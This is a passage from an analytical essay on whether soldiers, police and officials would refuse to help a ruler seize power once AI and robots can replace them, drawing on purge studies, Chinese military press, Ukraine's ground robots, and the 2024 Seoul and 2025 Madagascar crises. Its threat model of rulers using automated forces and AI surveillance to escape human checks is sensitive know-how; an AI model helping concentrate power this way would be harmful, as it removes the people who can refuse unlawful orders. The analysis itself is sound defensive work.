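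Rulers hold back from purges today partly because purges damage their own forces. In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, warns that leaders who fire their top generals may be sabotaging their militaries. Machines would remove that drawback, perhaps while human forces could still threaten the ruler. Suppose that by the fourth year of automation, machines can guard the capital but human brigades still have their weapons. The ruler could then manage without a brigade's colonel but would still have reason to fear him. That period is probably more dangerous for the colonel than either the first year, when the ruler needs him, or the tenth, when he no longer matters.

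Even a ruler who keeps his word may die or lose power while the colonel is still alive. If the colonel leaves his post at 45 and there is a 3 per cent chance each year that the ruler dies or falls, there is about a two-thirds chance that somebody else will be in charge before the colonel is 80. The new ruler will owe him nothing and may gain support by punishing the people who helped the old one. But an impatient colonel gives less weight to losses far in the future. With the discount factor used earlier, losing a pension after twenty years removes only about 12 per cent of its value at the start, while losing it after five removes 59 per cent. A late successor is therefore a serious worry for him only if the successor would do something worse than stop the payments.

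### Dismissal, poverty and death

The word "purge" covers all of these outcomes and some milder ones. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* says that some researchers count only jailing and killing, while others include dismissals and demotions. Baturo and Olar object that existing work can lump purges together with ordinary reshuffles and tends to treat relations between autocrats and their officials as a conflict. Sudduth's count includes dismissals and demotions, and Sudduth regards the killing of large numbers of elites as very rare. A colonel who reads only that dictators often purge their officers could therefore overestimate the risk of execution.

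But some of the bad cases are recent. Goldring and Matthews give three examples in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*. In 2013 Kim Jong Un executed his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, and Xi Jinping imprisoned Bo Xilai, a former regional party chief. In 2017 King Salman of Saudi Arabia removed his crown prince, Muhammed bin Nayef, from all his posts. A dismissed helper can also be punished further. Saudi authorities detained bin Nayef in 2020.

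These fates imply very different discard values. In the earlier calculation, the colonel's D was about 60 if he could go back to ordinary work, 0 if he was left with nothing, and −100 if he faced prison or death. In an automated economy, the ruler could impoverish him just by doing nothing. (If machines took everyone's jobs, though, the colonel might have been just as poor had he refused, so this counts against serving only if his refusal could have prevented it.)

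The colonel doesn't know which he will get, so he has to average them according to how likely each one is. With a replacement risk of 0.3 a year, and refusal still worth 60, the results are:

| Ordinary life | Left with nothing | Prison or death | Average D | Value of serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 52 | about 65 |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 46 | about 61 |
| 75% | 20% | 5% | 40 | about 56 |
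| 85% | 0% | 15% | 36 | about 53 |

A self-interested colonel who otherwise expects an ordinary life should refuse once the chance of prison or death passes about 9 per cent. A ruler could therefore treat nine out of ten former helpers decently and still give him reason to refuse. Someone who had helped to seize a capital could reasonably put his own risk at 5 per cent or at 15, and none of the purge studies measures it closely enough to show which is right.

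## Whether enforcers would see replacement coming in time

A colonel can't act on a danger he doesn't expect. The colonel in the hypothetical case can easily foresee his replacement because the head of government has openly announced a defence programme without brigades. Real enforcers would have to work out their prospects from what their superiors tell them and the equipment that arrives at their bases.

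### What Chinese officers read about AI

China's military leaders have assured their officers for years that AI will not take over command. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Lim (2026) counted how often this assurance appears in the People's Liberation Army Daily. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and its editors print nothing without authorisation.

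Lim collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to pick out about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim then searched their full text for phrases that leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander, such as "the commander decides". The number of articles containing these phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Because this method counts wording rather than judging what each author meant, an article that merely explained the term "human-in-the-loop" might count as an assurance of human control.

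Meanwhile, Xi Jinping has removed five of the six members he appointed to the commission in 2022. The last two, removed in January 2026, were Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the only men left at the top with much operational experience. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that Xi hopes machines can make up for losing them.

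Lim calls the newspaper's message a promise, which suggests that it is meant to reassure officers who might worry about machines. The article counts support this only weakly. The number of articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same years, from 967 to 2,513. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, while those asserting the commander's authority grew by a factor of 3.4. So among articles where the subject could naturally come up, the assurance became only slightly more common, if at all. Most of the increase seems to come from more writing about AI.

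The assurance also looks like doctrine. Authors were already making it in 2018, well before the recent purges, and they argue mainly that a machine can't bear responsibility for a war. They use operational language more than 20 times as often as the language of party control. Researchers also seem to follow the rule in practice. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes a virtual commander that leads simulated wars at the National Defence University. Its creators confine it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead the armed forces.

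Doctrine probably explains what the authors write, and the growth in AI coverage explains most of the change in how often they write it. The articles should give an officer little comfort, because a human commander can have the final say over a force that has no colonels in it. Xi could satisfy the rule by commanding the machines himself, and so could the head of government in the invented case. Years of articles about the value of experienced commanders also did not protect the five commission members, though they lost their posts to a purge rather than to AI.

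Officers also can't learn much from the absence of a warning. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discuss AI and the quality of its data, but none mentions that purges give officers a reason to send false reports, which would corrupt the data that military AI learns from. Lim can't tell whether nobody at the newspaper has noticed this or nobody is allowed to print it. If editors can't criticise Xi's purges, they presumably couldn't warn officers that he meant to replace them either.

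They do print general speculation. Rong and Hu (2025) told the newspaper's readers, mostly serving soldiers and armed police, in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* that some people expect AI to push humans off the battlefield entirely. Readers had reason to take the article seriously because Hu designed the army's first large computer wargaming system, though it concludes that AI must stay under human control. The navy's newspaper ran a series to help its personnel understand this kind of warfare, which included Zhang's (2024) *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*. The series also explained Xi's call for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". A Chinese sailor therefore has good reason to expect more machines, but knows much less about what his leaders will do with him once they have them.

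### Governments that have announced their plans

Some governments talk openly about automating their staff's work, though so far they mostly mean civil servants. In April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents, which carry out series of tasks with little supervision, would take over half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, promises "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says ministers' performance ratings will depend partly on how fast they adopt the agents. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) gives the same target and timetable.

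The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, promised to train every federal employee and said that "people come first". The message at an August workshop for more than 100 federal officials was "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In November the cabinet approved a strategy that includes training 80,000 federal employees, Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap*.

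A federal employee would still struggle to work out from the UAE's target whether he will have a job in 2028. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company's chief information officer, says the government can reach 50 per cent if it counts services that AI only assists. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still hold back full autonomy in complex decisions. On his reading, the government could meet its target and keep most of its staff.

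Russian officials have heard less clear statements about whether AI will replace them. In April 2025 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told a Moscow forum that "half of the officials can definitely be replaced", according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%* (2025). The Moscow Times' *Senior Russian Lawmaker Rejects Idea of AI Deputies* (2025) reports that he meant half of the "simple and routine" ones. It also reports that the speaker of the lower house rejected AI legislators because machines lack "conscience and responsibility".

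By June 2026, Shadayev was complaining that very few of his fellow officials used AI every day, and he wanted to make AI skills compulsory for them, as Interfax's *Шадаев предложил добавить к обязательным требованиям для чиновников владение инструментами ИИ* (2026) reported. The finance minister, Anton Siluanov, has since said that AI makes it possible to talk about cutting public-sector staff, according to Life.ru's *ИИ уже работает в Минфине*, though he admitted that adoption was slower than he would like. An official who remembered the 2025 claim but saw little AI in use in his own office could easily decide that ministers exaggerate.

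### Robots at the front

Soldiers have better evidence about whether they will be replaced, at least in Ukraine, where the army is short of infantry and has bought ground robots in large numbers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. Ukrainian forces completed more than 9,000 ground-robot missions in March 2026, up from fewer than 3,000 five months earlier, according to KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month*. Robots have become the main way to resupply the most exposed positions, and they also bring back the wounded.

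The defence ministry planned to deploy 25,000 of these vehicles in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, and wants robots to handle all front-line supply, according to Newsit's *Ουκρανία*. In April President Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had taken an enemy position without infantry. He has since asked industry for at least 50,000 ground robots, ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026) reported in July. In September the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, launched an "Army of Robots" to take over the deadliest jobs, according to *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026).

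Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, says in HotNews.ro's *Ucraina pregătește o nouă revoluție tehnologică pentru forțele sale* that robots could allow the army to withdraw up to 30 per cent of its front-line infantry this year and perhaps 80 per cent in the near future. The remaining soldiers would become a specialised elite.

Many of these robots still need a soldier to control them. The machine-gun turret pictured in Mukhina's article has an operator with a tablet, who may sit in a dugout hundreds of metres away. The turret protects the gunner without replacing him, and he can still decline to fire. Ukraine's robots also work in a war zone, where they mostly face enemy soldiers. The colonel's brigade, by contrast, would have to stop ambulances and members of parliament and decide which of them to let through.

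Police forces do many jobs, and some are much easier to automate than others. Software can already do part of a detective's work. A Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged about 8,700 officials. But somebody still has to make the arrests. Crowd control, which the colonel's ruler also wants to automate, involves physical work among people who may not obey.

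### Turning a forecast into a yearly risk

An enforcer who has a date in mind can convert it into the replacement risk, h, used in the earlier calculations. Let T be the number of years after which he thinks it equally likely that machines have or haven't taken over his work. If the risk is the same every year, his chance of still having his post after T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. Setting that equal to one half gives:

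h = 1 − 0.5^(1/T)

If we use the colonel's usual figures and assume he is left with nothing after replacement (D = 0), serving is worth the following amounts, compared with 60 for an ordinary life.

| Median years to replacement, T | Yearly risk, h | Value of serving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | about 27.5 |
| 6 | 11% | about 50 |
| 9 | 7% | about 60 |
| 16 | 4% | about 72 |
| 24 | 3% | about 80 |

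So he should refuse if he expects replacement within about nine years, and serve if he expects it later. (If he could count on a secure pension, T would hardly matter.)

The available forecasts fall on both sides of nine years. The UAE's target would give a federal employee a T of 2, if AI taking over half the work eliminated half the jobs and every employee was equally likely to lose his. Biletskyi's 30 per cent in a year gives almost the same T for a front-line infantryman, if being withdrawn from the front meant being dismissed. The experts Human Rights Watch cited in 2012 thought fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, which is 6 to 16 years from 2026. The colonel would refuse if he expected the earlier date and serve if he expected the later one.

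Forecasts of when AI will automate programming, or match people at intellectual work generally, are easier to find than forecasts of robot soldiers, but they differ by decades, and a colonel can't use them to work out when robot soldiers will arrive. Before an AI that programs better than any human could block a road, a factory would have to build a robot for it to control and a general would have to agree to rely on it, which could take years. Robot soldiers could also arrive before such an AI. Ukraine's ground robots already do some infantry work without general AI, and a ruler may need only enough machines to hold the capital.

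T will also differ between enforcers. Lim argues that planning and decision-support systems learn from readiness reports and personnel records, so they will learn from the lies that frightened officers write in them. Targeting systems have less of this problem because they learn mostly from sensor data. In a purged army, then, machines might be able to replace a gunner before they could replace a staff officer.

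An enforcer who can't choose between forecasts should average the value of serving under each one, not the forecasts themselves, because only one of them will come true. Suppose the colonel thinks T is equally likely to be 2 or 24 years. Serving is worth 27.5 in the first case and 80 in the second, for an average of about 54, so he should refuse. Averaging the forecasts would give him 13 years, at which serving looks worth about 68. That figure is misleading because, compared with replacement at 13 years, replacement at 2 lowers the value of serving by more than replacement at 24 raises it.

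The answer changes again if the colonel can learn which forecast is right. Serving is worth about 64 if he serves for a year, finds out, and goes home if replacement is close. That figure includes the chance that the machines arrive during the year, but it holds only if his ruler lets him leave. A colonel who expects good warning therefore has more reason to start serving than one who expects none. This is a problem for the legislature, which needs him to refuse in the first three days.

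### How an attentive enforcer could still miss it

Machines usually take over tasks rather than jobs, whereas the formula treats replacement as something that happens on a particular day. Russia's labour minister, Anton Kotyakov, estimates that AI could fully take over about 7.5 per cent of work functions, according to Kommersant's *Котяков рассказал о перспективе замены части трудовых функций нейросетью*, and he insists he isn't talking about job cuts. Each step may well involve none. A brigade works better when it no longer has to drive its own supply lorries, and its colonel may feel more important.

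The colonel's bargaining power may not shrink in step with his workload. Suppose that holding a road requires people to bring supplies, keep watch and stop traffic, and that machines take over the supplies in year two, the watching in year four and the traffic in year six. After year four the colonel still has nearly all his power, because the ruler can't hold the road without him, though he might think he has only a third of it left. In year six he loses it all at once. Powell's bargains fail when power shifts suddenly, and a ruler who automates one task at a time could cause such a shift without anyone planning it.

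Kind words about human staff are poor evidence of a ruler's plans, because a ruler who meant to discard his officers would probably praise them too. Suppose a colonel thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his ruler plans to replace him. Suppose also that 95 per cent of rulers with such a plan would promise that people come first, as would 90 per cent of rulers without one. Hearing the promise should raise the colonel's estimate only to about 21 per cent. He would learn much more from seeing the army stop admitting officer cadets. If 60 per cent of rulers with the plan would do that, but only 5 per cent of those without it, his estimate should rise from 20 to 75 per cent.

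The kind words are often sincere. A 25-year-old Ukrainian soldier who calls herself Athena told KATC that robots had made her work safer, and she is surely right. Ukraine is automating to defend itself against an invasion with too few soldiers, and an officer there who refused to work with robots would be getting his own men killed. A would-be autocrat with a real foreign enemy could truthfully give the same explanation. His officers would have no reason to object until he turned the machines on the capital, and he might not have thought of doing that when he bought them.

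It is harder to judge whether a ruler could replace enforcers in secret. Davidson and colleagues describe a secret build-up in which AI makes weapons without human workers, but the technology for that doesn't exist yet. However, a ruler doesn't have to hide the robots if he can hide who controls them. An officer might watch a thousand machines arrive at his base, learn to maintain them, and still have no way of checking whether they would obey him, the defence ministry or only the ruler.

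### What a ruler can't easily hide

A programme large enough to replace an army would leave many traces. The American researchers Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, whose work Lim discusses, used thousands of Chinese military procurement requests to study how far the army's AI projects had got. They found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and tracking at sea. If foreigners can learn this much from purchasing documents, a Chinese officer who works with the equipment should be able to learn more about his own branch.

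New machines also need trained people. In Ukraine, 167 units have made ground robots part of their normal operations, and units spend the credits they earn for successful missions on more robots. Tens of thousands of soldiers must have seen this. The UAE can't train 80,000 employees to work with AI agents without telling them that the agents are coming. Even the officials whom Zero Trust monitored worked out what it was doing, and they pressured local governments, which began to shut it down in 2019.

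This makes complete surprise unlikely for a whole army, though a small force guarding one palace might not notice a few dozen machines. Some people will also know more than others. A logistics officer who signs for robots every week will know the delivery dates long before an infantry captain does, and the budget staff will know whether anyone has set aside money for pensions. The colonel, who commands both supply officers and infantry, could learn much of this by asking his subordinates.

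An enforcer would still have to guess the ruler's intentions, and procurement records would help him only a little. He might learn from them that machines will be able to hold the roads in year six, but not whether he will spend year seven on his estate or in prison. A soldier can know that robots are coming and still reasonably think they will replace someone else.

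## Whether enforcers who expect replacement can refuse together

Suppose the colonel correctly foresees that AI will replace him and would rather not serve. If he refuses alone, the ruler can arrest him and give his brigade to his deputy the same day. If most of the other commanders refuse too, the ruler has nobody to send to arrest them. So each commander has to guess what the others will do.

### When refusal pays only in company

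In the earlier calculation, serving was worth 27 to a colonel who faced a replacement risk of 0.3 and expected nothing afterwards, and an ordinary life was worth 60. Suppose he can have that life only if enough others refuse to stop the ruler. Otherwise the ruler punishes him, which makes refusal worth −20. If p is his estimate of the chance that enough others join him, he should refuse when:

60p − 20(1 − p) > 27

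This requires p to be above about 59 per cent. For some enforcers, the choice doesn't depend on p. If the colonel expected prison or death after replacement, serving would be worth −46, and he should refuse even if he was sure to fail. If he could count on a secure pension, serving would be worth 71, more than even a successful refusal.

Suppose that five brigades are near enough to the capital to matter, and that the ruler fails if three of their colonels refuse. The colonel then needs at least two of the other four to join him. If he thinks each of them has a 40 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do is about 52 per cent. That is too low for him to refuse, so he serves. He would refuse if he put each colleague's chance above about 44 per cent. If the others reason in the same way as he does, all five serve, although each would be better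 off if they all refused.

The colonels could settle this by talking, but any one of them might report the conversation. A public signal can also settle it, because it creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the legislature writes privately to each colonel to say that the ruler's orders are unlawful, none of them knows whether the others got the same letter. If the speaker reads the letter out on live television, each colonel knows that the others have heard it, and that they know he has. His estimate for each colleague might then rise from 40 to 50 per cent, which puts the chance of success at 69 per cent. He can also work out that his colleagues' estimates have risen, which gives him a reason to raise his own again.

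The head of government in the invented case has openly announced the defence programme, so the colonels have common knowledge of the danger. But they don't know which of them he has made promises to, or which of them would act on their own fears.

One colonel who refuses on grounds of conscience can lead the others to refuse. Suppose one of the five would find serving so shameful that he values it at −30. He refuses even if he expects to fail. If he refuses publicly, each of the other four needs only one of the remaining three to join them, and will refuse if he thinks each of those three has more than about a 26 per cent chance of refusing. At 40 per cent, all four now refuse, but they all serve if the ruler can remove the first man before anybody hears of his refusal.

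### Soldiers who wait to see who is winning

Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that soldiers face this kind of problem in a coup. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. In that period, half the countries in Asia and 80 per cent of those in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt, according to a review in Lawfare.

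Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each soldier mainly wants to be on the same side as the others. Other scholars had treated them as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, in which soldiers back the side they prefer. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers want to be on the same side because people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. So plotters try to make officers believe that most of the army has already joined the coup, which becomes true if enough officers believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook's review.

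Singh's main evidence comes from Ghana, which had several coups. In April 1967 a lieutenant drove to the capital with about 120 men, seized the radio station and announced that the army had taken over. The rebels killed one of the country's most powerful generals, but the attempt failed. In June 1979 soldiers freed Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer on trial for a failed mutiny a few weeks earlier, and took him to the radio station. He told the country that rank-and-file soldiers had taken charge, and by the end of the day the government had fallen.

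In Singh's wider data, coups led by senior officers succeed more often. This fits the theory, because a general can call the other commanders together and speak as if the outcome were already decided. But rank isn't always enough. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, secret police and interior ministry, who formally commanded nearly all the country's armed men, tried to take power together. Their coup collapsed within three days. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had climbed onto a tank outside his parliament and denounced them, and anyone who saw the pictures knew he was still free.

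Singh studied attempts to take power rather than refusals to help. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because plotters who already have more support can more easily look like winners. Still, if he is right, a ruler can defeat a refusal by telling each colonel that the other four have agreed. The colonel has no safe way to check, and he would need to hear from the others before the same claim persuaded them to agree.

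### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to cancel it. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes how crowds gathered outside during the episode, which lasted about six hours. It is as close to the colonel's case as any recent event, because an elected leader already in office asked soldiers to stop a legislature from working.

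Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, head of the army's Special Warfare Command, obeyed the order to send special forces to the building. He says he then received an order to drag the lawmakers out. Three days later he told opposition lawmakers on a YouTube broadcast that this order was clearly illegal and that the soldiers would have had to answer for it in court if they had carried it out. According to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024), he said he knew that disobeying would count as insubordination, but "I did not relay it".

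One of his subordinates, Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, who commanded an airborne brigade, testified that Kwak did pass the order on, in a phone call shortly before one in the morning. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, Lee said Kwak told him to break down the door, drag the lawmakers out and cut off the electricity if necessary. Both men had reason to blame someone else. If Lee is right, the soldiers who held back were below Kwak in the chain of command.

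Witnesses also disagree about where the order came from. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Kwak first named the defence minister and later testified that the president had told him directly. Yoon denied giving the order before the Constitutional Court, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2025) reported that the former head of the Capital Defence Command at first said Yoon had given him such an order too, then retracted the claim a year later. But the soldiers didn't drag the lawmakers out. At about one in the morning the lawmakers voted to end martial law, and the troops left.

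No commander called on the others to refuse that night. Officers seem to have held back separately, while live broadcasts showed them all the same crowd and a parliament still meeting. The vote then gave them a public signal that the order had no legal basis.

Kwak's stated reason was partly selfish, or at least protective of his men, since he expected courts to punish whoever carried out the order. This makes sense only if he thought Yoon might lose, because an officer who expected a ruler to abolish the courts would have had no reason to fear them.

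Kwak refused a later order, but he had obeyed the first one and sent the troops. Prosecutors arrested him for that within two weeks, Fortune (2024) reported.

### Antananarivo, October 2025

Officers in Madagascar refused much more openly. Young people began protesting against power cuts and water shortages on 25 September 2025. The United Nations counted at least 22 deaths in the first days, including people killed by the security forces. President Andry Rajoelina said only 12 people had died and that all were looters and vandals.

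On 11 October Colonel Michael Randrianirina appeared in a video with soldiers from his unit, CAPSAT. He asked soldiers, gendarmes and police to "refuse to be paid to shoot our friends, our brothers and our sisters", according to SpaceWar's *Madagascar soldiers join protestors as thousands gather in Antananarivo* (2025). The soldiers told men in other camps to close their gates, wait for instructions and ignore their superiors. The video spread widely, and that afternoon the colonel and his men drove into the city with two armoured vehicles and opened a central square that gendarmes had blocked, according to allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025* (2026). The police, who had been firing tear gas, left as the soldiers arrived.

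Randrianirina said police had shot at his men as they passed a barracks, killing one. The next day CAPSAT claimed command of all the armed forces and named a new army chief. Dawn's *Madagascar president warns of coup attempt* (2025) reported that a gendarmerie unit that had been suppressing the protests then forbade its members to use force against citizens and said it was coordinating with CAPSAT. Rajoelina left the country that day. In about two days, the refusal had spread beyond one base and the president had fallen.

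CAPSAT handles administration, personnel and supplies, so it was unlikely to decide the matter by fighting. But it had put Rajoelina in power in 2009, and soldiers across the country knew it. "When CAPSAT moves, the game is over," the analyst Teresa Nogueira Pinto says in ADF's *Madagascar Faces Uncertain Future Under Military Rule* (2026). If soldiers generally believe this, CAPSAT needs very little force, because the others give way as soon as they hear it has moved. It was also independent. Rajoelina had tried to place loyalists in CAPSAT and other units so that nobody could repeat 2009, but he did not succeed in CAPSAT, the risk analyst Rose Mumanya says in DW's *Madagascar* (2025).

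The Koreans talked about the law, and the Malagasy soldiers talked about their friends and families. No one's statements suggest that fear of machines played a part in either refusal. People can evidently refuse out of respect for the law, conscience or ties to the crowd without considering whether they will be replaced. These two cases therefore can't show whether fear of replacement would make a refusal more likely.

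One remark in the Malagasy video comes close to the colonel's worry. The soldiers said that the superiors who gave such orders "will not take care of our families if we die", according to The Sun's *Madagascar army contingent urges security forces to refuse shooting orders*. They doubted that these superiors would look after them once they were no longer useful, and they said so publicly to persuade other soldiers.

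### When the refusers keep the power

Three days after the video, Madagascar's parliament impeached Rajoelina and the constitutional court handed his powers to Randrianirina. *Rebuilding and constitutional transition in Madagascar* (Ramasy, 2025) argues that this ruling legalised a coup. Many people approved. Ramasy cites a survey from late 2024 in which 60 per cent of Malagasy thought the army could legitimately take over when elected leaders abused their power.

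The constitution required an election within 60 days, but Randrianirina promised one within about two years. In April 2026, when activists called a march about the slow pace of reform, his government arrested some of them. One spent 13 days in a crowded cell. Another says the men who seized him put guns in people's mouths and threatened to kill them. "It's thanks to us taking to the streets... that they're in power today," a third activist says in Africanews' *Madagascar’s Gen Z protesters mark one year since Rajoelina’s fall* (2026). allAfrica's *Au moins 20 détenus politiques après un an de Refondation* reports that Amnesty International counts at least 20 political detainees and says the authorities arrested nine youth leaders over alleged plots because they had exchanged WhatsApp messages with opponents.

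ISS's *The Madagascar upheaval* cites the political scientists Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, who call a popular revolt that ends in a coup, like Madagascar's, a "coupvolution". They point to Egypt in 2013 and Sudan in 2019, where crowds also welcomed the soldiers and later regretted it.

The earlier figures show why the five colonels might be tempted to take power themselves. Once they have stopped the ruler, each can go home to a life worth 60. Suppose instead that they try to take power, with success worth 100, failure worth −100 and, as before, nothing in the first year. Trying is better than going home if the chance of success is above about 83 per cent. That is a high threshold for an ordinary plot, but these colonels have just learned that no force in the capital will fight them.

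Enforcers who refuse because they fear replacement may be especially reluctant to hand power back. An officer who objects to shooting civilians has what he wanted once the shooting stops, but one who fears for his career still has to worry, like the soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, that an elected government will do without him too. Officers who saved the legislature may therefore want to control its defence budget.

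Madagascar's new rulers seem to doubt their own soldiers as well. They have taken Russian arms and training, and the researcher Adrien Ratsimbaharison says in The Standard's *A year after military power grab, Madagascar awaits change* that they use the Russians "as a kind of mercenary to protect them". Their leader, a colonel, came to power because soldiers refused to defend his predecessor, so he has good reason to want guards from outside his own army.

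### How a ruler can keep his enforcers apart

A ruler who automates one brigade at a time makes joint refusal harder at each step, even if the remaining colonels are as unhappy as before. In the example, the ruler fails if three of the five brigades' jobs go undone. As machines take over some of the five jobs, a larger share of the remaining colonels has to refuse for the ruler to fail.

| Brigades replaced | Others who must join the colonel | Chance of refusing he must see in each |
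|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | about 44% |
| One | 2 of 3 | about 56% |
| Two | 2 of 2 | about 77% |
| Three | Refusal can't stop the ruler | – |

The colonels who have been replaced would probably have been keen to refuse, but they no longer have any service to withhold. Those who remain may also be slow to object, since they can see each dismissal as someone else's problem.

Private deals have the same effect. If the ruler secretly pays two colonels enough in advance to make serving worth more than 60 to them, they will never refuse, so a refusal can succeed only if the other three all join it. A false rumour of such deals would cost the ruler even less, because it would make each colonel think his colleagues less likely to refuse.

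AI could also help a ruler watch his staff. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. States now collect more data on their own officials, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems, so a leader could identify and punish large numbers of people he considers disloyal. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* points out that an AI system could detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own.

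But a ruler who has found a disloyal officer still needs someone to arrest him. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues more generally that surveillance doesn't enforce anything by itself, and that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Until machines can make the arrest, the ruler has to send one brigade against another, and the colonel commanding the second brigade may be wavering too.

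Surveillance systems also make mistakes. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. They argue that better computers can't solve this problem because real threats are so rare.

This protects enforcers much less than it protects the public. Suppose 400 of a ruler's 2,000 officers would refuse if others did. A system with the same accuracy would flag 396 of them and only 16 loyal officers. The ruler would know whom to fear, but he would then have to use the remaining officers to arrest a fifth of the force. The arrests would also show everyone how many officers had been willing to refuse.

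In practice the system would probably do worse. An officer who would refuse only if he thought success 59 per cent likely may have done nothing yet that a machine could detect. Officers who know they are being watched will also pretend to be loyal, which economists call preference falsification. This deceives their colleagues as well as the ruler, so each officer may put the others' chance of refusing at 40 per cent when it is really 60. Anastasopoulos and Lian think surveillance gets much of its power from what people believe about it, and that fear can turn quickly to anger once gaps in the surveillance become common knowledge. A colonel who openly refused and was still free the next morning would expose one of those gaps.

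### Keeping refusal possible

A legal duty to refuse unlawful orders can make the colonel more willing to refuse. Until now, we have assumed that serving is worth 27 to him whoever wins. If courts would punish him for serving when the refusal succeeded anyway, serving would be worth −20 in that case. He would then refuse if he put each colleague's chance of refusing above about 38 per cent, instead of 44. At the 40 per cent used earlier, all five would refuse. The threat is real. In September 2026 a court in Madagascar sentenced Richard Ravalomanana, a former top security official, to ten years' hard labour for his part in the previous year's crackdown. But a court that works for new military rulers can also be used against their opponents.

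A legal duty to refuse also helps officers coordinate, because each can expect the others to object at the same point. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) calls the people who resisted in South Korea the crisis's hidden heroes. But the law has to make clear where that point is. Kwak saw at once that dragging lawmakers out of parliament was illegal, but he had already sent soldiers to the building. The colonel's orders are to hold some roads for three days, which a ruler could describe as a security exercise. By the time anyone gave a plainly criminal order, the brigades would be in place. A useful law would therefore name the early steps, such as keeping legislators from reaching the chamber, and forbid officers to take them on the executive's word alone.

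Officers also need a way to report an order while there is still time to stop it. Kwak told lawmakers about his order three days later. If he could have reported it that night to a parliamentary committee with the power to publish it, every other unit would have known about the order and his objection within minutes. The law would have to protect officers whose reports turned out to be wrong, and the committee would have to check reports quickly, because a rival could use the same channel to spread a false alarm like the one that sent the Praetorians after Pertinax. Nagawa argues more generally that the laws protecting officials' independence need updating for an age of data. For enforcers, that could mean forbidding the executive to search their messages or track their movements without a judge's approval.

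If a legislature published how many autonomous machines the forces had bought and who could command them, officers wouldn't have to work this out from delivery notes, and each would know that the others had read the same figures. Defence ministries would object, with some reason, that foreign enemies would read them too. But the ministries could keep the machines' ranges and weaknesses secret and publish who commands them, which is what officers most need to know.

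The hardest choice is whether to give some units independent commands. If one office controls every unit, a ruler who captures it controls them all, and Rajoelina fell partly because one unit was outside his influence. But the same independence let that unit's commander take the presidency, and De Bruin found that new security forces raise the odds of a coup attempt, which is another reason not to create them carelessly. South Korea's soldiers went back to barracks after the vote, but parliament was still sitting there and the courts could still try their commanders. In Madagascar, the Senate had removed its own president, who was next in line to lead the country, and the court invited a colonel to take over. A legislator who wants officers to be able to refuse should therefore also settle, well before any crisis, which civilian takes charge afterwards.

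## Why engineers are in a different position from soldiers and police

Engineers would build the machines that replace the colonel's brigade in holding the roads. A ruler who automates his forces therefore needs engineers for longer than he needs soldiers, perhaps long after he has dismissed the last of them.

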